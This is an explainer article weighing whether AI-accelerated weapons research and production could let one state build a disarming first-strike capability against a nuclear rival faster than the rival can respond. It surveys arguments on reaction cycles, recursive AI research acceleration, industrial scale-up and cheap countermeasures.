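# Could an AI-Driven Military Buildup Outpace Rivals' Ability to Respond?

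## The two speeds being compared

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of keeping rivals from attacking by threatening them with nuclear retaliation. It works only if enough of a country's weapons would survive an enemy's best first strike to make that strike not worth launching. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that this condition could fail, because AI would speed up military research and production so much that one state could build the means to disarm a nuclear rival before the rival's government had noticed, decided on a response, funded it and put it into service. Other writers think governments would respond in time, or would attack the project before it was finished. The dispute is partly about sensors and factories, but much of it is about how long intelligence services, cabinets, parliaments and procurement offices take to do their jobs.

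### What a disarming strike has to achieve

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee this. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, supposed that the defender spread the bombers over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. Each bomber would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it, so the country would have essentially no second-strike capability.

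Surviving is also only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. The force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order from someone still able to give it, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An enemy can concentrate on whichever hurdle the force seems least able to clear. So Wohlstetter thought deterrence had to be "the product of sustained intelligent effort". Lieber and Press (2017) came to much the same view six decades later in *The New Era of Counterforce*, where they call it "neither automatic nor permanent". According to the abstract of a conference talk with the same title, the two main ways states protect their arsenals are hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and hiding them, for instance in submarines, but better accuracy and remote sensing have already made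 both less effective.

*Counterforce* means aiming at an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems instead of at its cities. A *disarming strike* is a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. In an interview released in March 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to prevent an effective second strike. The attacker can destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the nuclear command, control and communications networks (NC3) that carry the launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles fired in return.

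Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, breaks the attacker's task down further. The attacker has to find and destroy the submarines and the mobile, truck-mounted launchers that Russia and China use, and hit every silo. It has to stop the victim from launching on warning (firing back on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed). It needs defences against the missiles it misses. Its leaders also have to be willing to attack despite a taboo on nuclear use that has lasted since 1945.

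These things have to happen at nearly the same moment, and nobody can rehearse them on the real target. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lalwani's co-author and fellow guest on 80,000 Hours, said one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so the plan could fail if even one escaped.

Specialists disagree about how close to perfect the strike must be, and the answer determines when an attacker counts as ready. Winter-Levy described two camps. The one that dominates among academics holds that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" camp, which US government policy has long favored, sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so an attacker who shared its view would be ready sooner.

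### Why the threatened state has to do something

Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on anything Moscow cares enough about. Russia's ability to threaten nuclear escalation limits what the United States can demand. A government that lost its ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike would lose that protection, even if nobody fired a missile.

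Waiting to see what happens is also dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses "strategic stability" for a balance in which no state feels it needs to start or escalate a war it hasn't deliberately chosen. A state's doubt about its own second strike undermines this balance, because a state that expects to lose its weapons in a crisis has a reason to use them first. The article also describes how fear of losing a very fast, AI-driven conventional war could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards pre-delegation, which gives commanders further down the chain authority to fire. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Goldstein and Salib likewise expect threatened states to adopt high-risk strategies to keep their ability to retaliate.

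The alarming responses are also the quick ones. A government can change its alert posture far faster than it can build a submarine. Safer countermeasures, such as decoys and new launchers, often have to be funded and manufactured first. A state that runs out of time for these may instead respond in a way that could start a war by accident.

### Winter-Levy's comparison

Asked on 80,000 Hours how a very rapid rise in AI capability would affect deterrence, Winter-Levy said the critical question was how fast, in calendar months or years, AI advances and that progress translates into an advantage, compared with how fast the states whose arsenals it threatens adapt. If those states adapt more slowly, windows of vulnerability open.

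The first speed depends heavily on how quickly the attacker can turn AI advances into military advantage. The attacker is a state too, with its own testing, doctrine and committees, and Winter-Levy expects those to lag well behind the technology, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear retaliation. A laboratory breakthrough does not immediately give a state the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Comparing the pace of AI research directly with the pace of a defence ministry therefore leaves out the attacker's own delays.

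An AI-driven buildup could outpace a rival's response in two ways. AI might go through a *fast takeoff*, rising from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or months. Or AI might progress at an unremarkable pace while the threatened government responds slowly for political or bureaucratic reasons. Most of this literature concerns a combination of the two, which can be called *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but human deliberation and institutional schedules do not.

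### From noticing to fielding

The second speed is the length of a *reaction cycle*, which runs from first noticing a threat to having a response in service. For example, suppose a rival starts launching radar satellites that could, with enough of them in orbit, track mobile missile launchers.

A state's response starts when its intelligence agencies, or the military units that track objects in orbit, notice a rival's buildup. How long that takes depends heavily on what the rival is building. Winter-Levy contrasted projects that change the physical world, such as filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, with software that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects. Other states can watch the physical projects being built, but they may never learn about the software, in which case they would not begin to respond.

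*Interpret.* Analysts in the intelligence agencies, the defence ministry and the nuclear command then have to work out what the satellites are for. The same hardware could be used for crop monitoring, conventional war and missile hunting. Competent people get such judgements wrong. Wohlstetter cites the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime military experience, who wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Two years later it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry hydrogen bombs. Blackett was working from public information, and the relevant fact had been secret.

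The head of government, the defence minister and their security advisers decide how to respond. They may choose more launchers, decoys, tunnels or jammers, or try to negotiate a treaty. The armed services also give their views, often on which service should get the new programme.

To fund the choice, the defence ministry writes it into a budget, the finance ministry resists, and in a democracy the legislature votes. In the United States, Congress has to appropriate the money, normally one year at a time. In China, the Communist Party leadership faces no independent legislature, but it still has to take the money from something else.

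To build and field equipment, procurement officials write contracts, companies or state factories design and produce it, and the armed forces test it, train crews and put it into service.

When a rival changes its doctrine, military staffs rewrite plans and crews learn to operate differently. New launchers that keep to the old routes and timetable may be nearly as easy to find as the ones they replaced.

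In practice, these stages overlap, which shortens the cycle. Crews can start taking different routes before any new trucks arrive, and a worried ministry may pay for design studies while analysts are still arguing about what the satellites do. Disagreement can lengthen the cycle by sending a decision back to the analysts or a budget back to the cabinet. The later section "How long nuclear establishments take to decide, pay and build" gives measured durations.

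### The window of vulnerability

With those stages in hand, the comparison becomes a subtraction. Start both clocks on the day the buildup begins:

**window of vulnerability = time the defender needs to field its answer − time the attacker needs to be ready**

If the result is zero or negative, the answer is in place by the time the attacker is ready, and there is no window.

In an example with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, the defender takes 8 years to respond: 1 to notice the threat, 1 to interpret it and decide what to do, 2 to fund an answer, and 4 to build it while changing doctrine. An attacker who needs 6 years gets a window of 2 years, from year 6 to year 8, while one who needs only 2 years gets a window of 6.

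The two attackers also face the defender at very different stages. In year 6 the defender is halfway through construction and may already have some new launchers in the field. In year 2 it has just made its decision and has not yet secured the money, so it has only the arsenal it started with and whatever it can improvise.

The window cannot be longer than the defender's reaction cycle. An attacker who was ready on the first day would have an 8-year window here, and further AI progress could not lengthen it. The length of the reaction cycle therefore deserves as much attention as AI forecasts, which tend to get most of it.

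The subtraction treats "ready" as a fixed date, though the two camps above would choose different dates. It assumes that the defender's answer works and that the attacker does not respond with a countermeasure of its own. It also doesn't account for whether the attacker knows the window is open or would dare to use it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize this last gap, since a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese warhead would have to risk the country on the system being right.

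### A similar sum in arms control

People who verify arms treaties have asked for decades whether they would discover cheating by the other side early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this question to AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites a 1989 US government assessment for START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arms. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. The six stages above divide the same sequence more finely.

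Gan considers a hypothetical agreement in which two countries pause frontier AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader takes time to find out (the detection delay) and more time to restart its own programme (the implementation delay). Unless the pause is due to end sooner, the two delays together must be shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up. Gan's "response window" is the time available for detection, which is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay.

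In Gan's model of an AI treaty, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheats from the first day. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the follower needs only about 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed. Gan says these figures are illustrative, and the scenario covers only AI programmes, not missiles or submarines.

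The inequality also applies to a military buildup, but implementation takes up a much larger share of the response time. Gan tests implementation delays of zero, one and two months, because restarting a paused research programme is quick. A threatened nuclear state has to build things, which takes much longer. In the invented example, implementation takes 7 of the 8 years, so even if the state detected the 6-year attacker's project instantly, its response would be a year too late. Better spying helps, but it isn't enough when the stages after detection take longer than the attacker's whole project.

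The shrinking window also means that a rival that has automated its weapons engineering, but not yet built much with it, may look no more dangerous than it did last year even though there is less time to respond to it. Applying this to nuclear forces is an inference that Gan's argument does not make.

### Three views of the race

Pimpale argues that a state with a large AI lead could build up its military faster and more cheaply than its rivals could counter, opening a window of military advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such windows could emerge but think threatened states would probably adapt in time, because the attacker needs near-perfect success, which the defender only has to prevent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state may sabotage or attack a rival's superintelligent AI project before it is complete if it sees the rival heading for a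 decisive military advantage and cannot keep up.

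## The case that a buildup would outrun the response

Pimpale's argument is one version of a case that several writers have made since 2024. They differ on dates and on how much faith they have in superintelligence, but they all argue that AI systems will take over most research work and that weapons research will speed up too. The threatened state's analysts, ministers, legislators and procurement officials, meanwhile, would keep working at about today's speed. The attacker would therefore have its satellites, interceptors and targeting software in service while the defender was still partway through its reaction cycle.

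The argument depends most on the step from research in general to weapons research. Few people in this literature doubt that AI will speed up some kinds of research. The disagreement is over how much of the speedup on computers would carry over to building weapons that work at sea or in orbit.

### Research effort and waking hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the fullest account of why research as a whole would accelerate. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year, and the stock of hardware for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total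 research effort while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI's total research effort matches that of humans, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible much sooner, total research effort starts growing at close to the AI rate.

Progress grows less than proportionally with research effort, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total effort, a little less than one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after reaching parity with human effort, or roughly ten-million-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and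 scarce laboratory equipment, and the scenario still exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand.

Much of the argument depends on that assumed allowance for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend it partly by pointing out that the century of progress in a decade is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a lack of progress in particle physics. But an attacker planning a disarming strike needs progress in particular fields, such as ocean sensing and missile defence, where people have to test hardware outdoors.

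Under *asymmetric acceleration*, technology speeds up but the people who have to respond to it do not. If every process in history sped up by the same factor, the same events would simply happen sooner. To illustrate the asymmetry, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening in a world where everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a tenth of a normal waking day, so people would experience technology as advancing ten times faster. They also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its real speed, so that it lasts only 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours.

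The thought experiment fits cabinet decisions better than weapons procurement, where much of the delay comes from annual budgets, queues and test schedules that continue while officials sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse separately note that many institutions keep rigid schedules. They accept that AI advisers could help leaders considerably, but expect human brains and institutional calendars to keep limiting the pace of good decisions.

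### The two clocks of defence planning

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, apply the argument to weapons planning. All three list Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, as their affiliation. They describe defence planning as relying on two synchronised clocks, one for the pace of a country's own defence developments and one for the pace of science and technology, which determines what its adversaries could build. A planner who orders a submarine for service until late in the century has to guess what instruments other states will have by then. The guess is reasonable as long as science moves at a familiar speed, but Generous and colleagues think AI will end that.

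Their evidence is three cases in which AI beat the forecast that a sensible analyst would have made around 2010 or 2015:

- Accuracy on the hardest problems in a regular protein-structure competition rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, in the 2070s.
- The developers of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, report that it runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. With computers doubling in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have delivered that gain in about 2045.
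- AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. At the older rate of about 2,500 a year, finding them would have taken some 160 years.

These large jumps show that extrapolating from a field's past can fail badly, but they carry over less well to fielded weapons because all three are computations. AlphaFold learned from a big public archive of structures that laboratories had already worked out, and no such archive exists of a rival's submarines on patrol. The compounds are predictions of what would be stable, and somebody still has to make a material, shape it into armour or a missile's nose, and test whether it holds up.

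Suppose simulation takes up two years of a ten-year weapons programme. Making it 45,000 times faster, as in the weather case, would save almost all of those two years, but no further speedup in simulation could shorten the other eight. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale accepts that this limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to his own forecast. Even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

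Generous and colleagues make a better argument about the economics of search. Some military problems take expert knowledge to solve, but proposed solutions are easy to check. Their examples are designing shaped charges (explosives formed to focus their blast), code-breaking algorithms and methods for identifying undersea vehicles. Six mathematicians might produce one promising idea for a code-breaking algorithm in a year, for roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they can be worth running even if they are far worse than the mathematicians on each attempt. This argument fits code-breaking very well. It fits submarine detection if the attacker has good recordings to check candidates against, though a method that works on old recordings may still fail against a quieter submarine in different water.

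The same paper concedes that, as far as its authors know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. It adds that a state with such a breakthrough would keep it secret. That is true, so the lack of evidence can't count for much in either direction.

### Undersea sensing at ten times the speed

The best-known worked example is in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper with two others, so the two papers are not independent sources. The example concerns the Columbia class, twelve ballistic-missile submarines that the United States plans to keep in service until late in the century. The first is due for completion in 2031.

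If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, then by 2040 the science would reach the level it would have reached in 2130 at the old pace. Pruet and colleagues conclude that before the last of the twelve submarines is first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected at the end of the class's life. Their figures imply that the class would retire around 2080.

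The result is very sensitive to the multiplier. If the acceleration begins in 2030, sensing reaches the level once expected for 2080 after 50 years divided by the speed-up:

| Speed-up from 2030 | Year in which sensing reaches the level once expected for 2080 |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2035 |
| 5 times | 2040 |
| 2 times | 2055 |
| None | 2080 |

If new sensors were developed ten times as fast as before, the fleet would face a lifetime's worth of them four years after the first submarine is due. If they were developed only twice as fast, the navy would have 25 years to redesign, which is long even for submarine building. Pruet and colleagues suppose the tenfold speedup and say they avoid predicting timelines.

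The example also covers only the science, and it assumes that a century of progress at the old pace would be enough to find a submarine. The attacker's navy would still have to buy the new sensors, spread them across an ocean and learn to trust them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on this kind of assimilation. He compares a military that can't absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The case for a window of vulnerability therefore requires the attacker to absorb the technology better than the defender does.

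### From an AI lead to a disarmed rival

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an early and very confident statement of the whole argument. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers and to push military technology through a century of change in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of a couple of years would then mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough. He thinks that dominance would "likely" include the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's territory, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Pruet and colleagues group the essay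 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, as works that examine how even a small initial lead could give a nation a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner's historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and about equal in numbers to the American-led coalition. The coalition, with a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The war is good evidence that a lead of a couple of decades can decide a conventional battle. It provides very little evidence about disarming a nuclear power, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition could afford to miss some targets. The coalition's soldiers also already had the more advanced equipment when the war began.

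*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, gives two conditions that would have to hold for Aschenbrenner to be right. Superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, and that leap must defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If the gains come gradually, rivals can build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see where the project is heading and interfere with it.

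A sudden leap may be necessary to outpace a rival with a strong AI programme, but a rival without one may fall behind even if progress is gradual. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on AI and deterrence, makes this distinction. It argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because each advance arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust, which might not have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers. The post judges that an American attempt to outpace China would probably fail, since China could use its own AI to keep renewing its second-strike capability. In the post's account, Russia's arsenal would also give it time to respond, but without an AI industry it could do little with that time.

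Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, with AI that can do most programming and routine office work, runs around the clock and has spread into the defence industry. The scenario requires neither a sudden leap nor superintelligence. In his June 2026 article, he expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once.

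Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need 2 to 5 years to achieve a breakout. The defender would be designing countermeasures during those years, but the attacker would be designing answers to them faster. If the defender takes 8 years to react, the hypothetical figure used in the earlier arithmetic, the window would be 3 to 6 years. However, Pimpale describes his analysis as qualitative, and both ends of his range are uncertain. A large AI lead also takes time to build, and the subtraction leaves out the head start a government would have if it began responding while the gap was still growing.

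### Why factories would speed up later

Pimpale's missile defence would include around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Research can make such a defence possible, but factories have to build the interceptors. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that physical production would accelerate after AI research does, and more slowly at first.

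AI-driven growth in physical production would start later than progress in AI software because physical work is harder to automate. Its tasks are more varied, and data on them is expensive to collect. The growth would also be slower, because machinery improves more slowly than software and takes longer to produce in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, and that robot technology takes perhaps 1 to 4 years to double. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build its first million.

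The early gains would come from AI directing human workers. In a note they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar guess that output would rise about tenfold as workers performed closer to the level of the best, firms were run better, and office workers moved into manual jobs. After that, robots would begin to build the factories that build more robots. The world's robot population most recently took 6 years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology, the first doublings would take about a year each. One of their estimates starts from American manufacturing, which in a year adds value equal to about half of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling in two years, which they shorten because automated plants could run day and night under better management.

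At one doubling a year, a hundredfold increase in production takes almost seven years. An attacker who had to wait that long would give the defender in the invented example nearly its whole reaction cycle. The delay could be shorter, because later doublings would come faster and the tenfold gain from better-directed human workers could arrive well before the robots. Even so, it weakens any version of the argument in which a vast missile shield is built within a year of superintelligence.

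Pimpale would reply that he doesn't rely on robots, because so much of the cost of aerospace hardware is office work. He cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they spend now, a two- or threefold saving that falls short of his tenfold one. The rest of the saving has to come from production. Pimpale argues that production spending includes plenty of engineering and overpriced components, but it also covers welding, assembly and metal.

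### How fast AI research is accelerating now

The first step of the argument has become much easier to check in the past few months. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and described a higher true figure as plausible. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

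On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The main measurement, quoted by the Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Its overall judgement, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that progress has roughly doubled on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though human researchers still run the process.

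Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic is about to list its shares and gains from looking fast. The August episode is evidence against exaggeration, since the company's public wording then was more modest than its private estimate. The finding is probably sound, but it covers only one company and one kind of work.

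Whether the acceleration will feed on itself is less clear. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one percent. Growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute if

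**effect of past progress on new progress + (effect of AI capability on new progress × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1**

A burst of progress fades if the value is below 1. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to reach that threshold. They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9 percent, and that this figure is rising. They published this in September, before METR's assessment. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

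Other economists get more dramatic results from similar assumptions. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and find that growth becomes unbounded within six years. By contrast, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction and repetition will build up as companies add more agents and computing power, so progress will look closer to linear in hindsight.

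Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to optimise AI, which might improve quickly, from its broader skills, which might improve much less. For a military buildup, this distinction matters more than the exact threshold because it makes a doubling of progress at Anthropic weak evidence about how fast ocean acoustics or interceptor design will advance.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a way to estimate the gap. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that if capabilities advance twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. That improvement depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10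 times because the easiest ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own boost at about 12 times.

So making researchers about ten times as productive has roughly doubled the pace of progress in a field whose experiments run on computers. The same formula gives a rough estimate for the undersea-sensing example. If labour and experiments count equally, a tenfold speed-up needs 100 times the research labour, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If sea trials and hardware count for four-fifths, it needs 100,000 times. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative growth rate, research labour in this field would grow 100-fold within about three years of AI matching its human researchers, and 100,000-fold within about seven. But the formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a missing experiment. Where it can't, the attacker's programme can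 go no faster than ships can test the sensors.

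## The case that rivals would adapt in time

Slow sea trials are one of several delays an attacker would face. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that the attacker would also have to get new systems through its own military bureaucracy, and that rivals would meanwhile be protecting their weapons. The essay is a version of their *Foreign Affairs* article, and they expanded on it in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025.

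The argument that rivals would adapt in time rests on four claims. First, an attacker needs near-perfect success, so a defender only has to restore doubt about the outcome and doesn't need to match the attacker's technology. Second, many countermeasures are cheap and simple. Third, rivals can see large military systems being built. Fourth, the attacker's own institutions slow the threat down, which people who expect a window of vulnerability tend to overlook when they count the defender's delays.

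### Certainty and doubt

A defender can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of destroying all its weapons by making each one slightly more likely to survive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the attacker has to destroy 300 weapons, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. Even with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon, the attacker has only a 74 percent chance of destroying them all. If the defender's precautions lower the chance for each weapon to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 300 falls to about 5 percent.

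The political scientist James Fearon also thinks that even a state without advanced AI would have many ways to keep an attacker's cities at risk. He makes this argument in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A state can create doubt for free by making some choices at random. If a general picks a plan by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. A launcher crew could pick its next hiding place the same way, though this wouldn't help if a satellite tracked the launcher there.

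The calculation overstates the defender's chance of keeping some launchers in one respect, because real failures would not be independent. If a targeting system works either on every launcher or on none, a 99 percent chance of destroying one is also a 99 percent chance of destroying them all. The attacker might also tolerate a few survivors, since, as Pimpale points out, a stronger missile defence allows a less thorough first strike. In the example above, an average of three targets survive. The attacker's missile defence might cope with three silo missiles, but three submarines could carry hundreds of warheads between them.

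*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position close to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's. It concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

However, keeping the attacker in doubt can prevent a first strike without restoring the defender's earlier confidence. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described crises between nuclear powers as contests of nerve, which favour the side more willing to risk escalation. A government that suspects a rival has found its submarines may become less willing to take that risk, even if the rival is far from sure it has found them.

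### Cheap countermeasures

Many of the countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani list need no advanced technology. Russia or China could hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers, and order the crews of real ones to transmit less and move at night or under cloud. At sea, a navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon repeats in a footnote the suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

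Measures like these could shorten the slowest stages of the reaction cycle. In the invented 8-year example, funding and building the countermeasure take 6 years. If nets and new routes were enough, and took only a year to fund and put in place, the whole response would take 3 years. Pimpale's attacker, who needs 2 to 5 years, would then have a window of at most a year.

Some of the low-tech options would take longer to put in place than one might expect. A faster launcher may need a new engine or chassis, and a submarine in Lake Baikal needs a base there. Some options also add danger. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves warn that fast-moving launchers have more accidents.

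Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the extreme end of this range. A threatened state might build a "dead hand" system that launches its arsenal automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. It might also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile where it is stored, which no missile shield could stop. Both measures would restore doubt, but at a severe risk of accident. A state could therefore adapt in time, in Winter-Levy and Lalwani's sense, and still leave everyone in more danger than before.

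Pimpale disputes how long countermeasures would stay cheap, using the *cost-exchange ratio*, or how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender. This is a serious objection to building more missiles and silos, but a much weaker one to using nets, radio silence or a changed timetable, which cost very little to begin with.

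### Seeing the buildup coming

A state will adopt countermeasures, such as hanging nets over its roads, only once it knows it needs them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to learn early about any large project. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy cited American discussion of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Nobody could build such a system in secret. Pimpale agrees that the projects needed by the attacker he describes would affect other governments' policies before they were complete.

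Russia has already responded to one such project, American missile defence. According to Fearon, its worries about these defences, and about the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, appear to have contributed to new delivery systems. Among them is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could intercept. American defences were never able to stop a full Russian attack, so Russia was responding to a threat that had not fully developed. This is decent evidence that nuclear states respond early to visible projects, but weaker evidence of how quickly they finish, since Russia was still developing Poseidon when Winter-Levy gave his interview.

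Winter-Levy concedes that software is the big exception. He thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Pictures of Chinese mobile launchers are also easy to find, because China parades them through Beijing. An AI system trained on this material might greatly narrow down where each launcher could be hiding, without the United States launching any new satellites that China could notice.

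China might still notice the AI progress behind the new system. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that security at US AI projects is unlikely to stop China from following their technical work. Delaney expects that a takeoff lasting months to years would leave China time to notice and respond. A much faster takeoff could surprise China, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

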